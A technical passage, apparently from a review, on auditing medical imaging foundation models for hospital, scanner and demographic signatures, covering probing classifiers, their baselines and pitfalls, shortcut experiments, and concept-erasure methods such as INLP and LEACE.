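Grisi and colleagues found that the revised index leaves out many patches. It counts a patch only if at least one of its few nearest neighbours is SO or OS, and on Camelyon 10% to 46% of patches qualified, depending on the model. A comparison of two models can therefore use a different set of patches for each.

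Their alternative gives every patch its own score. They find the five nearest SO neighbours and the five nearest OS neighbours, however far away these are, and take the average distance to each group:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

A positive margin means that a patch is closer to matching tissue from another hospital (SO) than to different tissue from the same hospital (OS). If the distances are 0.20 to the OS group and 0.30 to the SO group, the margin is −0.2, so the hospital outweighs tissue type for that patch.

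On Camelyon, 13 of 20 pathology models had a positive median margin, but every model had patches where the hospital signal dominated, from 9% of patches for GenBio-PathFM to 99% for Hibou-L. A model with a positive median margin can therefore still be prone to shortcuts on particular tissue. Grisi and colleagues also tested a model trained only on ordinary photographs, which had a higher median margin than 11 of the pathology models. Specialised training had made those 11 better at recognising tumours but had also made the hospital signal more prominent.

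### Testing whether the signature reaches the diagnosis

These indexes describe representations and don't involve a diagnosis. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested whether site information affects the final prediction. They used four binary diagnostic tasks on skin, breast and lung slides, and the slides for each task came from two centres. Six frozen foundation models turned each slide's patches into representations, and a small trainable network combined these into one prediction for the slide.

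The experiment varied how closely the diagnosis matched the centre in the training set. Carretero and colleagues measured the match with Cramér's V, which for two diagnoses and two centres is √(χ²/M). M is the number of slides, and χ² measures how far the counts are from what they would be if diagnosis and centre were unrelated. V is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the centre fully determines the diagnosis. This is what it means for an invented training set of 200 slides:

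| V | Malignant, centre A | Malignant, centre B | Benign, centre A | Benign, centre B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The early COVID-19 datasets correspond to the last row. Carretero and colleagues trained models at five values of V, using the same number of slides each time, and always tested them on slides where diagnosis and centre were unrelated. Accuracy fell as V rose, across models and datasets.

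Because the foundation models stayed frozen, the representations contained the same information at every value of V, so a classifier that did not use the centre should have been about equally accurate throughout. One that relied entirely on the centre would score 50% on the test slides, where the centre does not predict the label. The fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the classifiers had learned to use the site signature, whereas a probe on the same representations could only have shown that the signature was available.

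Less varied training data may also explain part of the fall, because at V = 1 the classifier sees malignant tissue from only one centre and benign tissue from only the other. Carretero and colleagues acknowledge that the design restricts which slides they can use. The result also concerns classifiers trained for the experiment. A finished product might rely less on the signature if its training data had a weaker link between hospital and diagnosis.

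Grisi and colleagues ran a similar test on individual patches with 20 models, and those with higher median margins tended to lose less accuracy as V rose. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, at hospitals absent from training. Models with higher accuracy on a probe for the centre tended to have lower margins, with a rank correlation of −0.94 on Camelyon. A high probe score for site can therefore be a useful warning when an auditor compares models.

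The nine-slide experiment is a counterexample, illustrating that a representation can hold both a strong slide signature and good biological information. HistoEncoder, a model trained on prostate tissue, revealed slide identity most clearly, with 90% accuracy, but was also the best at grading cancer on slides it hadn't seen, with 60% accuracy. Virchow2 revealed slide identity less clearly, at 81%, and graded new slides with only 47% accuracy. Nine slides are too few to rank models reliably.

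### Removing the signature

The easiest remedy is to correct the representations after the model has produced them. ComBat, a method from gene-expression research, estimates how each centre shifts and rescales every number in the representation, then reverses those changes. It is meant to leave biological differences intact.

Carretero and colleagues applied ComBat to all 48 combinations of foundation model, combining network and dataset, and scored each by the area under its curve of accuracy against V. For example, accuracies of 90%, 88%, 84%, 76% and 62% at the five values of V would give a score of 81. ComBat lowered the score in 34 combinations and raised it in 14, with an average change of −0.63 points. It often raised the score on one set of breast slides, by up to 7.8 points, and almost always lowered it on another, by up to 8.5 points.

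A lower summary score can mean that the classifier relies more on the centre, that it diagnoses less accurately at every V, or both. The 34 losses therefore show that ComBat isn't a reliable fix, but not that it strengthened the shortcut. Correction is especially hard when V is 1, because the average difference between the centres is then also the average difference between malignant and benign slides, and it is impossible to tell from the training slides alone how much of that difference comes from the stain.

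Other corrections have worked better. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports an experiment by Zhang, who added a layer to a frozen pathology model and trained it to keep a competing classifier from identifying the hospital. AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.579 for identifying the hospital, but only from 0.982 to 0.961 for disease. These figures don't show how the corrected model would do on a test like Carretero's. BIFOLD writes that the corrections tested on PathoROB substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate it.

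Several groups have instead retrained the foundation model itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Before retraining, its embeddings of patches from five Dutch hospitals clustered by hospital and not by whether the patches contained cancer. Afterwards they clustered by cancer status instead, even though none of those hospitals had supplied images for the retraining.

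With the signature removed, the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, although a few models got slightly worse on other benchmarks. Filiot and colleagues suggest that the signature had acted as noise, so removing it made the biology easier to detect. They also argue, from indirect evidence, that corrections to the finished representation cannot go deep enough, because the retrained models became insensitive to the scanner in much earlier layers. The team works for Waiv, which develops such models, and acknowledges that the index doesn't directly measure how well a diagnostic tool will work at a new hospital.

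*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (November 2026) presents a similar method that needs no diagnostic labels. It uses tiles that show the same spot of tissue under several stains and scanners. Contrastive training makes the representations of matching tiles more alike and those of different tissue less alike, which trains the model to ignore differences in stain and scanner. The method adjusts only a small set of added weights, so training takes little compute.

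### Why site is easier to audit than race

Hospitals normally know where they made an image, and many files also record the scanner. These records are more reliable than the race field on an admission form, so an auditor can use them as the correct answers for a probe. However, the label "hospital" combines several causes. In the five Dutch hospitals that Filiot and colleagues examined, the three that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster and the other two each formed their own, so the apparent differences between hospitals may have come mostly from their scanners.

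Auditors can separate such causes by experiment. A laboratory can scan one slide on several machines, or stain neighbouring slices of the same tissue in different ways, and any change in the output must come from the procedure. The public PLISM dataset has tissue from 46 organs in 91 versions, covering 13 staining conditions and seven scanners. When Li and colleagues compared models on it, changing the stain disrupted every model more than changing the scanner did. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* describes similar experiments on soft-tissue tumours. Some of the models were robust, especially after training that included a few slides with varied stains.

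A cheaper method is to simulate staining differences, as Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) do in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models*. They shift the colours of existing images towards measured staining conditions and record how model performance changes. No comparable experiment exists for race, because nobody can image the same patient again as a member of another group.

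Site also rarely has a legitimate role in diagnosis. The brand of scanner has no bearing on whether a cell is malignant, so if an auditor finds that it changes the result, the model has a fault. The hospital itself can be relevant, however. A doctor reasonably suspects pneumonia more readily where it is common, and a model that recognises the hospital may be doing the same. It would be safer to give the model the local disease rate explicitly, because a rate inferred from the equipment will be wrong as soon as the hospital replaces its scanner.

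Some objections apply to both site and race. De Jong and colleagues consider the argument that models can be expected to record differences between centres, because the images really do differ, and that developers can remove the centre's influence later. They doubt that developers can remove it cleanly, because centres treat different patients, so traces of the centre overlap with traces of disease.

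## How a probe is built and what its score means

Training a probe takes little compute, because the auditor trains only the probe's weights and leaves the audited model unchanged. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe's score depends on the choice of probe and the data used to train it, as well as on the model. An AUROC of 0.8 for race therefore means little until the auditor has something to compare it with.

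### From a frozen model to a score

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in the audit changes its weights.
2. Choose a layer, usually the last one before the prediction layer.
3. Run each image through the model and save the representation that this layer produces, together with the patient's recorded attribute.
4. Divide the patients into a training group and a test group.
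5. Fit a regularised logistic regression that predicts the attribute from the training patients' representations.
6. Calculate the probe's AUROC on the test patients, with an interval showing how uncertain it is.

Logistic regression gives each patient a probability of belonging to the group in question:

p = σ(v·z + c)

This is the prediction layer's formula with the probe's own weights v and constant c, so the probe looks for information that the prediction layer could also extract by weighing and adding. Fitting the probe means finding the v and c that minimise

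−Σ [a·log p + (1 − a)·log(1 − p)] + λ‖v‖²

where a is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and the sum runs over the training patients. The first part penalises wrong probabilities. A group member adds 0.1 to the total if p is 0.9, but 2.3 if p is 0.1. The second part is the regularisation, which adds up the squared weights and multiplies them by λ. It discourages large weights. Without it, a probe with 1,024 weights could fit coincidences among a few hundred patients that don't hold for anyone else.

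The auditor must choose λ without looking at the test patients. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) describes a typical way to do this. The researchers tried four penalty strengths, each time training the probe on four fifths of the training data and checking it on the remaining fifth. They then used the best setting to refit the probe on all the training data and scored it once on the held-out data. They also gave both classes equal total weight so that the larger one would not dominate the fit.

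Splitting by patient matters because patients often have several images. Glocker and colleagues' Stanford sample has 127,118 scans from 42,884 patients, about three per patient. If one patient's scans appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising that patient's ribs or pacemaker instead of features shared by the racial group. Glocker and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both kept all of a patient's scans in the same set.

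Auditors usually calculate the interval by bootstrapping. They draw a new test set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, then recalculate the AUROC, and do this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. If patients have several scans, each draw should keep a patient's scans together, because treating similar scans as independent would make the interval too narrow.

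Bootstrapping the test set doesn't show how much a probe's score depends on the original data split. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) repeated each main probe over 50 random splits of brain MRI scans from 546 people at six research sites. The choice of split could change the score for predicting site by 0.03 to 0.05. Pretrained networks clearly beat an untrained one in five of 30 comparisons on age, sex and autism diagnosis when one split was used, but in only one of the 30 when results were averaged over all 50 splits.

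A probe's score also depends on how the probe is fitted. Askari and Golnari fitted linear probes to the same BiomedCLIP representations in two slightly different ways and got scores of 0.68 and 0.70 for race, and 0.78 and 0.75 for age. Differences of a few hundredths between papers are therefore not worth explaining.

### What to compare the score with

A network with random weights has learned nothing, yet a probe on it often does well. Rahbar compared an untrained brain-MRI network with two copies of the same design, one pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans and the other on CT scans. The probes had to tell which of the six sites a scan came from. Rahbar rescaled their accuracy so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

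score = (accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

K is the number of categories, and accuracy is averaged over them so that large sites don't dominate. At the deepest layer, probes scored 0.96 on the untrained network, 0.95 on the one pretrained on brain scans and 0.93 on the one pretrained on CT scans. Rahbar then shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 values and gave these to a probe without using a network. That probe scored 0.95.

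The site signature was thus already plain in the scans and did not come from pretraining. If it had, cleaner training data might have removed it. Because it comes from basic properties of the image, developers have to remove it deliberately or change what they feed into the network.

An untrained network is a biased baseline because its random layers destroy some kinds of information more than others. Rahbar also tested records of how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together. A probe explained 51% of the variation in age from the raw records, but only about 5% after one random layer. The site score fell only from 0.81 to 0.65. A pretrained network could therefore easily beat an untrained one on age and still contain less information about age than the raw data. Rahbar recommends reporting comparisons with both the untrained network and the raw data.

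A network's general ability to process images can contribute to a probe's score. Askari and Golnari's probes recovered race from Stanford X-rays with an AUROC of 0.76 using DINOv2, a general-purpose model trained on everyday photographs. The AUROC was 0.68 with BiomedCLIP, which learned from biomedical images and text, and 0.78 with RAD-DINO, which learned from chest X-rays. Medical training was evidently not needed to encode race at this level.

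A model trained directly to predict the attribute from the image gives an upper reference point for the probe's score. If that model scores 0.95 and the probe only 0.80, the image contains considerably more information about the attribute than the probe can recover from the disease model.

To test the procedure itself, the auditor shuffles the labels, reassigning the recorded races to patients at random, and fits the probe again. On new patients it should score about 0.5, and a clearly higher score points to a fault such as a leak between the training and test data. One shuffle can give an odd result by chance, so *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) repeated the shuffle ten times and averaged the results.

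Shuffling labels within groups can also isolate a confounder. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a language-model probe that could have scored just by detecting how far along a chain of reasoning each representation came from. The researchers shuffled the labels only among representations from the same position, which kept the link between position and label but removed any other link between representation and label. Probes with the real labels still beat those with shuffled labels by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average.

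An auditor of medical images could shuffle race within each hospital in the same way. In the pooled test set of Lotfinia and colleagues, the hospital alone separated Asian from Black patients with an AUROC of 0.76. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could also score about 0.76, and a score of 0.80 on the real labels would then show little about race beyond the hospital.

Such a check exposed three faulty methods in *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026), which combines 13 methods for detecting sensitive attributes in representations. On artificial data that contained no signal, those three, none of them a probe, reported one every time. On Stanford X-rays, six to eight of the 13 methods detected sex, depending on the backbone. Excluding the three faulty methods reduced this to three to five of ten. Within each backbone, exactly the same methods flagged age as flagged race,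 which Cajas and colleagues attribute to reducing every result to a yes or no. Reporting a score with an interval gives more information than a yes or no.

### How flexible a probe should be

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the model's activations. A small neural network can combine them in more complicated ways, so it may find information that a linear probe misses. It may also score well by memorising training examples.

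In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this second effect in a language model called ELMo. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's representations. For comparison, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can solve the control task only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

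| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was hardly better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Using fewer hidden units made it more selective, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably make it more selective.

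Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a way to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects real encoding or the probe's own capacity. The method has also drawn criticism. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing technique that tagged 74% of words correctly on a control task, which should have marked it as unselective, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The researchers questioned the assumption that a representation contains nothing about the control task's random tags, because each tag depends on the word and the representation contains the word.

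Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply control tasks beyond single words. For medical images, the closest equivalent of a word is probably a patient. An auditor could give each patient a random label shared by all their scans. If the data is split by patient, no one in the test group appears in the training group, so memorising labels doesn't help and the control should score about 0.5. A higher score would suggest that some patients appear in both groups.

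A sound split therefore removes most of the memorisation problem, but flexible probes have another. Hewitt and Liang observe that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Such a probe is simply a race classifier that takes the representation as input instead of the image. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) adds that larger probes need more training data, and that with too little data or poor settings they can do worse than smaller ones. On BiomedCLIP's representations, Askari and Golnari's neural probe scored 0.68 for race and their linear probe 0.70.

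Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to prefer. Belinkov describes one camp that wants the most complex probe, because it gives the best estimate of how much information is present, and another that wants simple probes, because they find what is easily accessible. It makes sense for an audit to report both scores. The linear score shows what a typical prediction layer could extract, and the flexible score shows what a more complex classifier on the same representation might.

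### Glocker and colleagues' chest X-ray study

Glocker and colleagues (2023) applied most of these comparisons to one disease model. They wanted to check Gichoya and colleagues' inference that a successful race probe on a disease model indicates a risk that the model uses race.

Their argument with coloured shapes distinguishes three cases. Two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe each shape, a network learns to sort the shapes by colour, and an auditor then probes the network for shape:

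- If colour depends only on x₁ and shape only on x₂, the network has no reason to keep x₂, and the probe fails.
- If colour and shape each depend on both numbers but combine them differently, the network keeps both, and the probe succeeds although shape is irrelevant to colour.
- If nearly all circles are blue and nearly all crosses orange, sorting by colour also sorts by shape. The probe succeeds, and the network's decisions can't be separated from shape.

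Even a perfect probe score doesn't distinguish a model that uses a sensitive attribute from one that only encodes it, so a positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show use.

They then trained the same race probe on four versions of the DenseNet-121 network. The table gives the AUROC for separating each group from the other two on Stanford X-rays.

| What the backbone learned from | White | Asian | Black |
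|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labels, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease labels, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A model trained only on White patients could not have learned to link race with disease, yet its probe scores for race match those of the model trained on all patients. Similarly, a probe for sex reached an AUROC above 0.90 on a disease model trained only on men. The scores are therefore not evidence that the model learned to recognise race from training on disease labels.

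These results don't show that the race information is harmless either. The photograph-trained network also encodes race, and a disease classifier built on that network could learn to use it. The comparison shows where the information came from, but not whether the prediction layer uses it.

Glocker and colleagues looked in two further ways for signs that the model used the attributes it encoded. First, they trained a network jointly on disease, race and sex, with one backbone and separate prediction layers. If race helped to predict disease, learning it explicitly might improve the diagnosis. Joint training brought no improvement. The AUROC for "no finding" at Stanford was 0.86 with joint training and 0.87 without it, and in Boston it was 0.85 in both cases.

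They compared a probe on an ordinary disease model with the jointly trained network, and the probe did worse by an average of 0.17 AUROC for race and 0.07 for sex. An ordinary model may already recognise race, so that explicit labels would add nothing, but they argued that the probe should then have done about as well as the jointly trained network. The gap shows that race was less accessible in the ordinary model, though a model could still use the weaker signal that remained.

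Second, Glocker and colleagues inspected the representations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the representations vary most. In the ordinary model, the strongest direction separated healthy patients from ill ones. The plots showed no obvious grouping by race or sex, but younger patients clustered with healthy ones. In the jointly trained model, sex dominated the strongest direction, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. Because these directions are at right angles to each other, the researchers took this as a sign that disease and race were largely unrelated in the model's decisions.

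Plots like these can easily miss differences between groups. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) examined six models that learned from X-rays paired with text. Its plots showed no clear patterns by sex, race or age, but small neural probes recovered all three attributes from every model. The differences between groups were spread thinly over many of the numbers, so they did not show up along any single direction. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge the limits of visual inspection and also ran statistical tests, which found that the ordinary model's scores for pleural effusion were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients.

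### What changed when the test sets matched

Part of the difference in errors between groups could come from differences between their patients in the test set. At Stanford, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than patients in the other groups, and fewer of them had pleural effusion. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test sets so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and disease rates. They used one decision threshold for all patients, set to give an overall false positive rate of 20%.

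| Result for Black patients | Original test set | Matched test set |
|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false positive rate, Stanford | 23% | 20% |
| "No finding", false positive rate, Boston | 25% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, sensitivity, Stanford | 71% | 72% |
| Pleural effusion, sensitivity, Boston | 79% | 80% |

For "no finding", where a false positive means the model classified an ill patient as healthy, matching removed the gap at Stanford and most of it in Boston. The gap remained for pleural effusion. In the matched Stanford set, the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.87 respectively.

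The two outputs come from the same representation, so the race probe has a single score for both. An auditor could not have predicted from that score that only one of the two gaps would disappear after matching.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's patients. The differences between groups stayed much the same, which suggests that they came from the test patients and not from what each model had learned. But both models could also have learned the same mistakes, for example if the reports at both hospitals understate a condition in the same group. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but they caution that they could have missed weak links.

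### The same test on mammograms

Khara, Trivedi and colleagues repeated the probe comparison on breast images in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (2024). Breast density is the share of a breast that looks white on a mammogram. Dense tissue can hide a tumour and raises the risk of cancer. The data came from 23,057 women at four Emory University hospitals, and radiologists had graded the density in each examination on a four-level scale.

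The team trained three density models, one on Black women, one on White women and one on both. Then they froze each backbone and trained a new final layer to tell Black women from White women.

| Model | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Density model, Black women only | 0.81 |
| Density model, White women only | 0.83 |
| Density model, both groups | 0.79 |
| Model trained directly on race | 0.95 |

The density model trained on both groups had the lowest probe score of the three, although it should have had the highest if exposure to both groups had taught it to recognise race. Density varies somewhat with race, but not enough to explain the scores. With the mix of densities in the test set, a perfect density reading would separate Black from White women with an AUROC of only about 0.57.

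Khara and colleagues conclude that their findings "provide confidence that racial information is not utilised" for density prediction. The probe results alone can't support this conclusion, because all three backbones contain race information that a prediction layer could use. The accuracy figures are better evidence, since all three models graded density correctly for 80% to 83% of women in each racial group, including Asian women, whose images were not used to train any of the models.

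A model that is equally accurate across groups could still be biased. It could overestimate density in one group and underestimate it in another while making the same number of mistakes in each. Radiologists' grades were also used as the correct answers, so a model that copied a racial difference in their grading would look accurate. The replication isn't fully independent, since Glocker co-wrote it and the team included staff of Kheiron Medical Technologies.

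### Why a failed probe doesn't clear a model

A probe can fail for several reasons even when the model uses the attribute, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it. It would be proof if a probe were like a medical test that never misses a case, as Glocker and colleagues suggest.

The simplest is that a linear probe can miss information that a flexible one finds. These are some of the AUROCs from Sourget and colleagues:

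| Model and attribute | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, sex | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| CheXzero, sex | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BioViL, race | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| MedImageInsight, sex | 0.98 | 0.97 |

An auditor with only a linear probe might have concluded that MedCLIP hardly encodes sex and BioViL does not encode race. Sourget and colleagues tuned only the learning rate of their linear probe, so part of the gap may be another kind of false negative, caused by incomplete training.

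Linear probes are especially unreliable after someone has removed the linear traces of an attribute. When Askari and Golnari did this to RAD-DINO's representations, the linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a neural probe still scored 0.994. Kim and colleagues found the same for race, where a neural probe still scored 0.91 after linear removal.

When a model's prediction layer is linear, a linear probe is enough to detect differences between groups' average scores, but it can miss differences in the decisions based on those scores. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is equally often −1 or 1 for men and equally often −3 or 3 for women. The average is 0 for both groups, and a linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. But if the model flags everyone above 2, it flags half the women and none of the men.

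Probing the wrong layer can also miss an attribute. In Rahbar's brain-MRI networks, probes on the middle layer explained 36% to 43% of the variation in age, but probes on the last layer explained only 2% to 13%. The lower range is the relevant one for a classifier that uses only the last layer. Many networks that outline organs or tumours also pass their middle layers directly to the part that produces the output, so an auditor has to probe those layers too.

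Small groups make a negative result hard to interpret. In the Boston sample that Glocker and colleagues used, the test set has 9,901 White patients but only 562 Asian patients, and a single hospital may have far fewer. Suppose a test set has 20 members of a group and 1,000 other patients, and the probe's AUROC is 0.60. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.73, which is consistent with both no encoding and fairly strong encoding. The probe also performs worse if its training set contains only a few members of the group.

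A probe can be trained only on data in which the attribute is recorded and varies. The NIH chest X-ray collection lists sex and age but not race. In the Boston data, Kim and colleagues had body-mass index for only 70% of patients. All the mammography machines in Khara and colleagues' study came from one manufacturer, so they could not have used a probe to test whether their models encode the manufacturer.

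Auditors can measure how much a negative result rules out by planting a signal of known size. Cajas and colleagues did this with artificial data, shifting a few numbers in one group's representations relative to another's. Five of the 12 methods they tried detected a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, and eight detected a shift of 0.8. An auditor could add similar shifts to a real model's representations and find the smallest one that the probe reliably detects, since a negative result doesn't rule out signals weaker than that.

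## Testing whether a finished model uses what it encodes

An auditor with access to a model's internals can test whether it uses an attribute it encodes by inspecting the weights of its prediction layer, or by altering the representation and checking whether the disease score changes. Altering the image also works without that access. None of these tests changes the audited model's weights, and all are more direct than the joint training and feature inspection that Glocker and colleagues tried.

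### Comparing the attribute with the prediction weights

The prediction layer computes a raw score, w·z + b, and converts it into a probability. Suppose an auditor averages the representations of each of two patient groups and subtracts one average from the other to get a list of differences, d. The groups' average raw scores then differ by exactly w·d, because the constant b cancels out.

For example, a representation might have two numbers, the first with the same average in men and women, and the second 0 for every man and 2 for every woman. The difference between the group averages is then d = (0, 2), and a probe can tell men from women perfectly, whatever the prediction layer's weights w are. If w = (1, 0), the prediction layer doesn't use the second number, and w·d is 0. If w = (1, 0.5), w·d is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so women get raw scores 1 higher than men with the same first number. A man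 with a raw score of −1.39 has a predicted risk of 20%, while a woman with the same first number has a raw score of −0.39 and a predicted risk of about 40%.

Some auditors divide w·d by the lengths of w and d to get a cosine, which is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide. In a representation of 1,024 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine about 0.03 away from zero, so a cosine of 0.05 is barely larger than chance would produce. But a small cosine can still matter if w or d is long. w·d itself is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the raw score.

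The probe's weights may point in a direction that the model doesn't use, so they aren't a safe substitute for d. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests this for birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. The experiment takes a prompt about someone born in the 1920s and replaces the part of its representation along the probe's direction with the same part from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. The paper concludes that probes fitted without regularisation favour directions that fail such tests.

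A non-zero w·d doesn't prove bias either, because one group may be sicker. Suppose a model gives every ill patient a raw score of 2 and every well patient −2. If 40% of group A and 20% of group B are ill, their average scores are −0.4 and −1.2. The difference is 0.8, although no patient's score depends on their group. To check for this, the auditor can calculate d separately for ill and well patients, which in this example makes both values of w·d zero. With real patients, some difference may remain even then, for instance because one group tends to reach hospital later and with more advanced disease.

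When disease rates differ, a w·d of zero should worry the auditor. In the same example, the two groups could have equal average scores only if the model scored group A's patients 0.8 lower than group B's patients with the same diagnosis, assuming it separates ill from well equally in both groups. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, in general, if disease rates differ, a linear score that separates ill from well cannot both have equal group averages and treat patients with the same diagnosis alike.

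### Erasing the attribute

Many models have several nonlinear layers between the representation and the output, so there is no single w to inspect. The auditor can instead erase the attribute from the representation and measure how the output changes.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes one predictive direction at a time:

1. Fit a linear probe for the attribute and note its weights, v.
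2. Remove the part of each representation that lies along v: z′ = z − (v·z / v·v) v.
3. Fit a new probe to the altered representations.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

This can take many rounds, because models often spread demographic information redundantly over a representation. Each round deletes a dimension, along with any medical information in it.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one calculation. For two groups, the formula that He and colleagues give simplifies to

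z′ = z − t·d, where t = d·Σ⁻¹(z − μ) / d·Σ⁻¹d.

μ is the average representation, and Σ records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The value t estimates how far a patient lies along the line between the two group averages, and LEACE moves the patient back along that line by the same amount. Of all linear methods that make the group averages equal, it changes the representations least. Once the averages are equal, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on the patients whose data the auditor used to fit the eraser. The guarantee doesn't extend to new patients or to nonlinear probes.

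Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021, tests whether a model uses an attribute by erasing it. The auditor records the model's outputs, erases the attribute from the representations, runs them through the unchanged later layers and compares the results. In the two-number example, LEACE gives everyone the same second number. With w = (1, 0.5), this removes the average score gap of 1 between women and men, and with w = (1, 0) no score changes. For a linear prediction layer, LEACE lowers each raw score by t × (w·d), so the auditor can already predict the result from the weights. The test is more informative when the later layers are nonlinear.

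Deleting any part of a representation can harm a model, so the auditor should repeat the test by deleting the same number of random directions. If the outputs change just as much, the first result is not evidence that the model uses the attribute. Random directions are a lenient comparison because they may carry less variation than the directions being tested. In a representation of 768 numbers, a random direction holds on average 1/768 of the total variation. A direction that separates patient groups may hold much more, so removing it may do more damage. A stricter control would use directions that carry a similar amount of variation to those being tested.

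### When erasure removes the wrong thing

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a probe for an attribute also picks up features that are merely correlated with it. Removing the probe's directions can therefore destroy information that the main task needs and still leave the attribute in place. Whether the output changes after the removal is then weak evidence of whether the model used the attribute.

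Both problems appear in an experiment by He and colleagues on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the attribute was whether the image showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a pneumothorax. The team erased tube status from the representations of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray foundation model, and then trained new classifiers. They compared LEACE with their own variant, which removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis.

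| AUROC | Before | After LEACE | After the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, tube status was still fairly easy to detect among patients with the same diagnosis. A routine check would have missed this, because a linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. The linear classifier also became much worse at finding collapsed lungs, especially in patients with tubes. For those patients, its AUROC for separating collapsed lungs from images with neither a tube nor a collapsed lung fell from 0.949 to 0.614.

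Race is much less closely tied to most diagnoses. In the New Zealand images, 88% of those with a tube and 11% of those without one showed a pneumothorax, a difference of 77 percentage points. The difference in pleural effusion between White and Black patients in Glocker and colleagues' Stanford sample was 8 points. He and colleagues give an approximation for the effect of such a difference, β, on comparisons between groups. If the AUROC within each group is A, erasure changes the AUROC between groups to

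Φ((1 ± β) · Φ⁻¹(A)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With A = 0.86 and β = 0.08, erasing race would lower the AUROC for ill White against well Black patients to 0.84, and raise it for ill Black against well White patients to 0.88. Erasing race from a chest X-ray model should therefore do far less damage than erasing chest tubes did.

### Erasing race, sex and age from X-ray models

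In the broadest medical test so far, Kim and colleagues removed 24 patient characteristics, one at a time, from six foundation models. Their probes recovered race with an average AUROC of 0.83, but removing it lowered diagnostic AUROC by only 0.0015, the 14th largest drop of the 24. The strength of the statistical link between a characteristic and a finding predicted the size of the drop much better than probe accuracy did, accounting for 51% of the variation.

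Because a linear subtraction leaves nonlinear traces, Kim and colleagues also tried a nonlinear form of INLP on five characteristics, with random directions as a control. The ranking stayed the same, with heart failure and age mattering most. The effects of sex and race were about a fifth as large as that of heart failure, so their low figures are less likely to be an artefact of the linear method.

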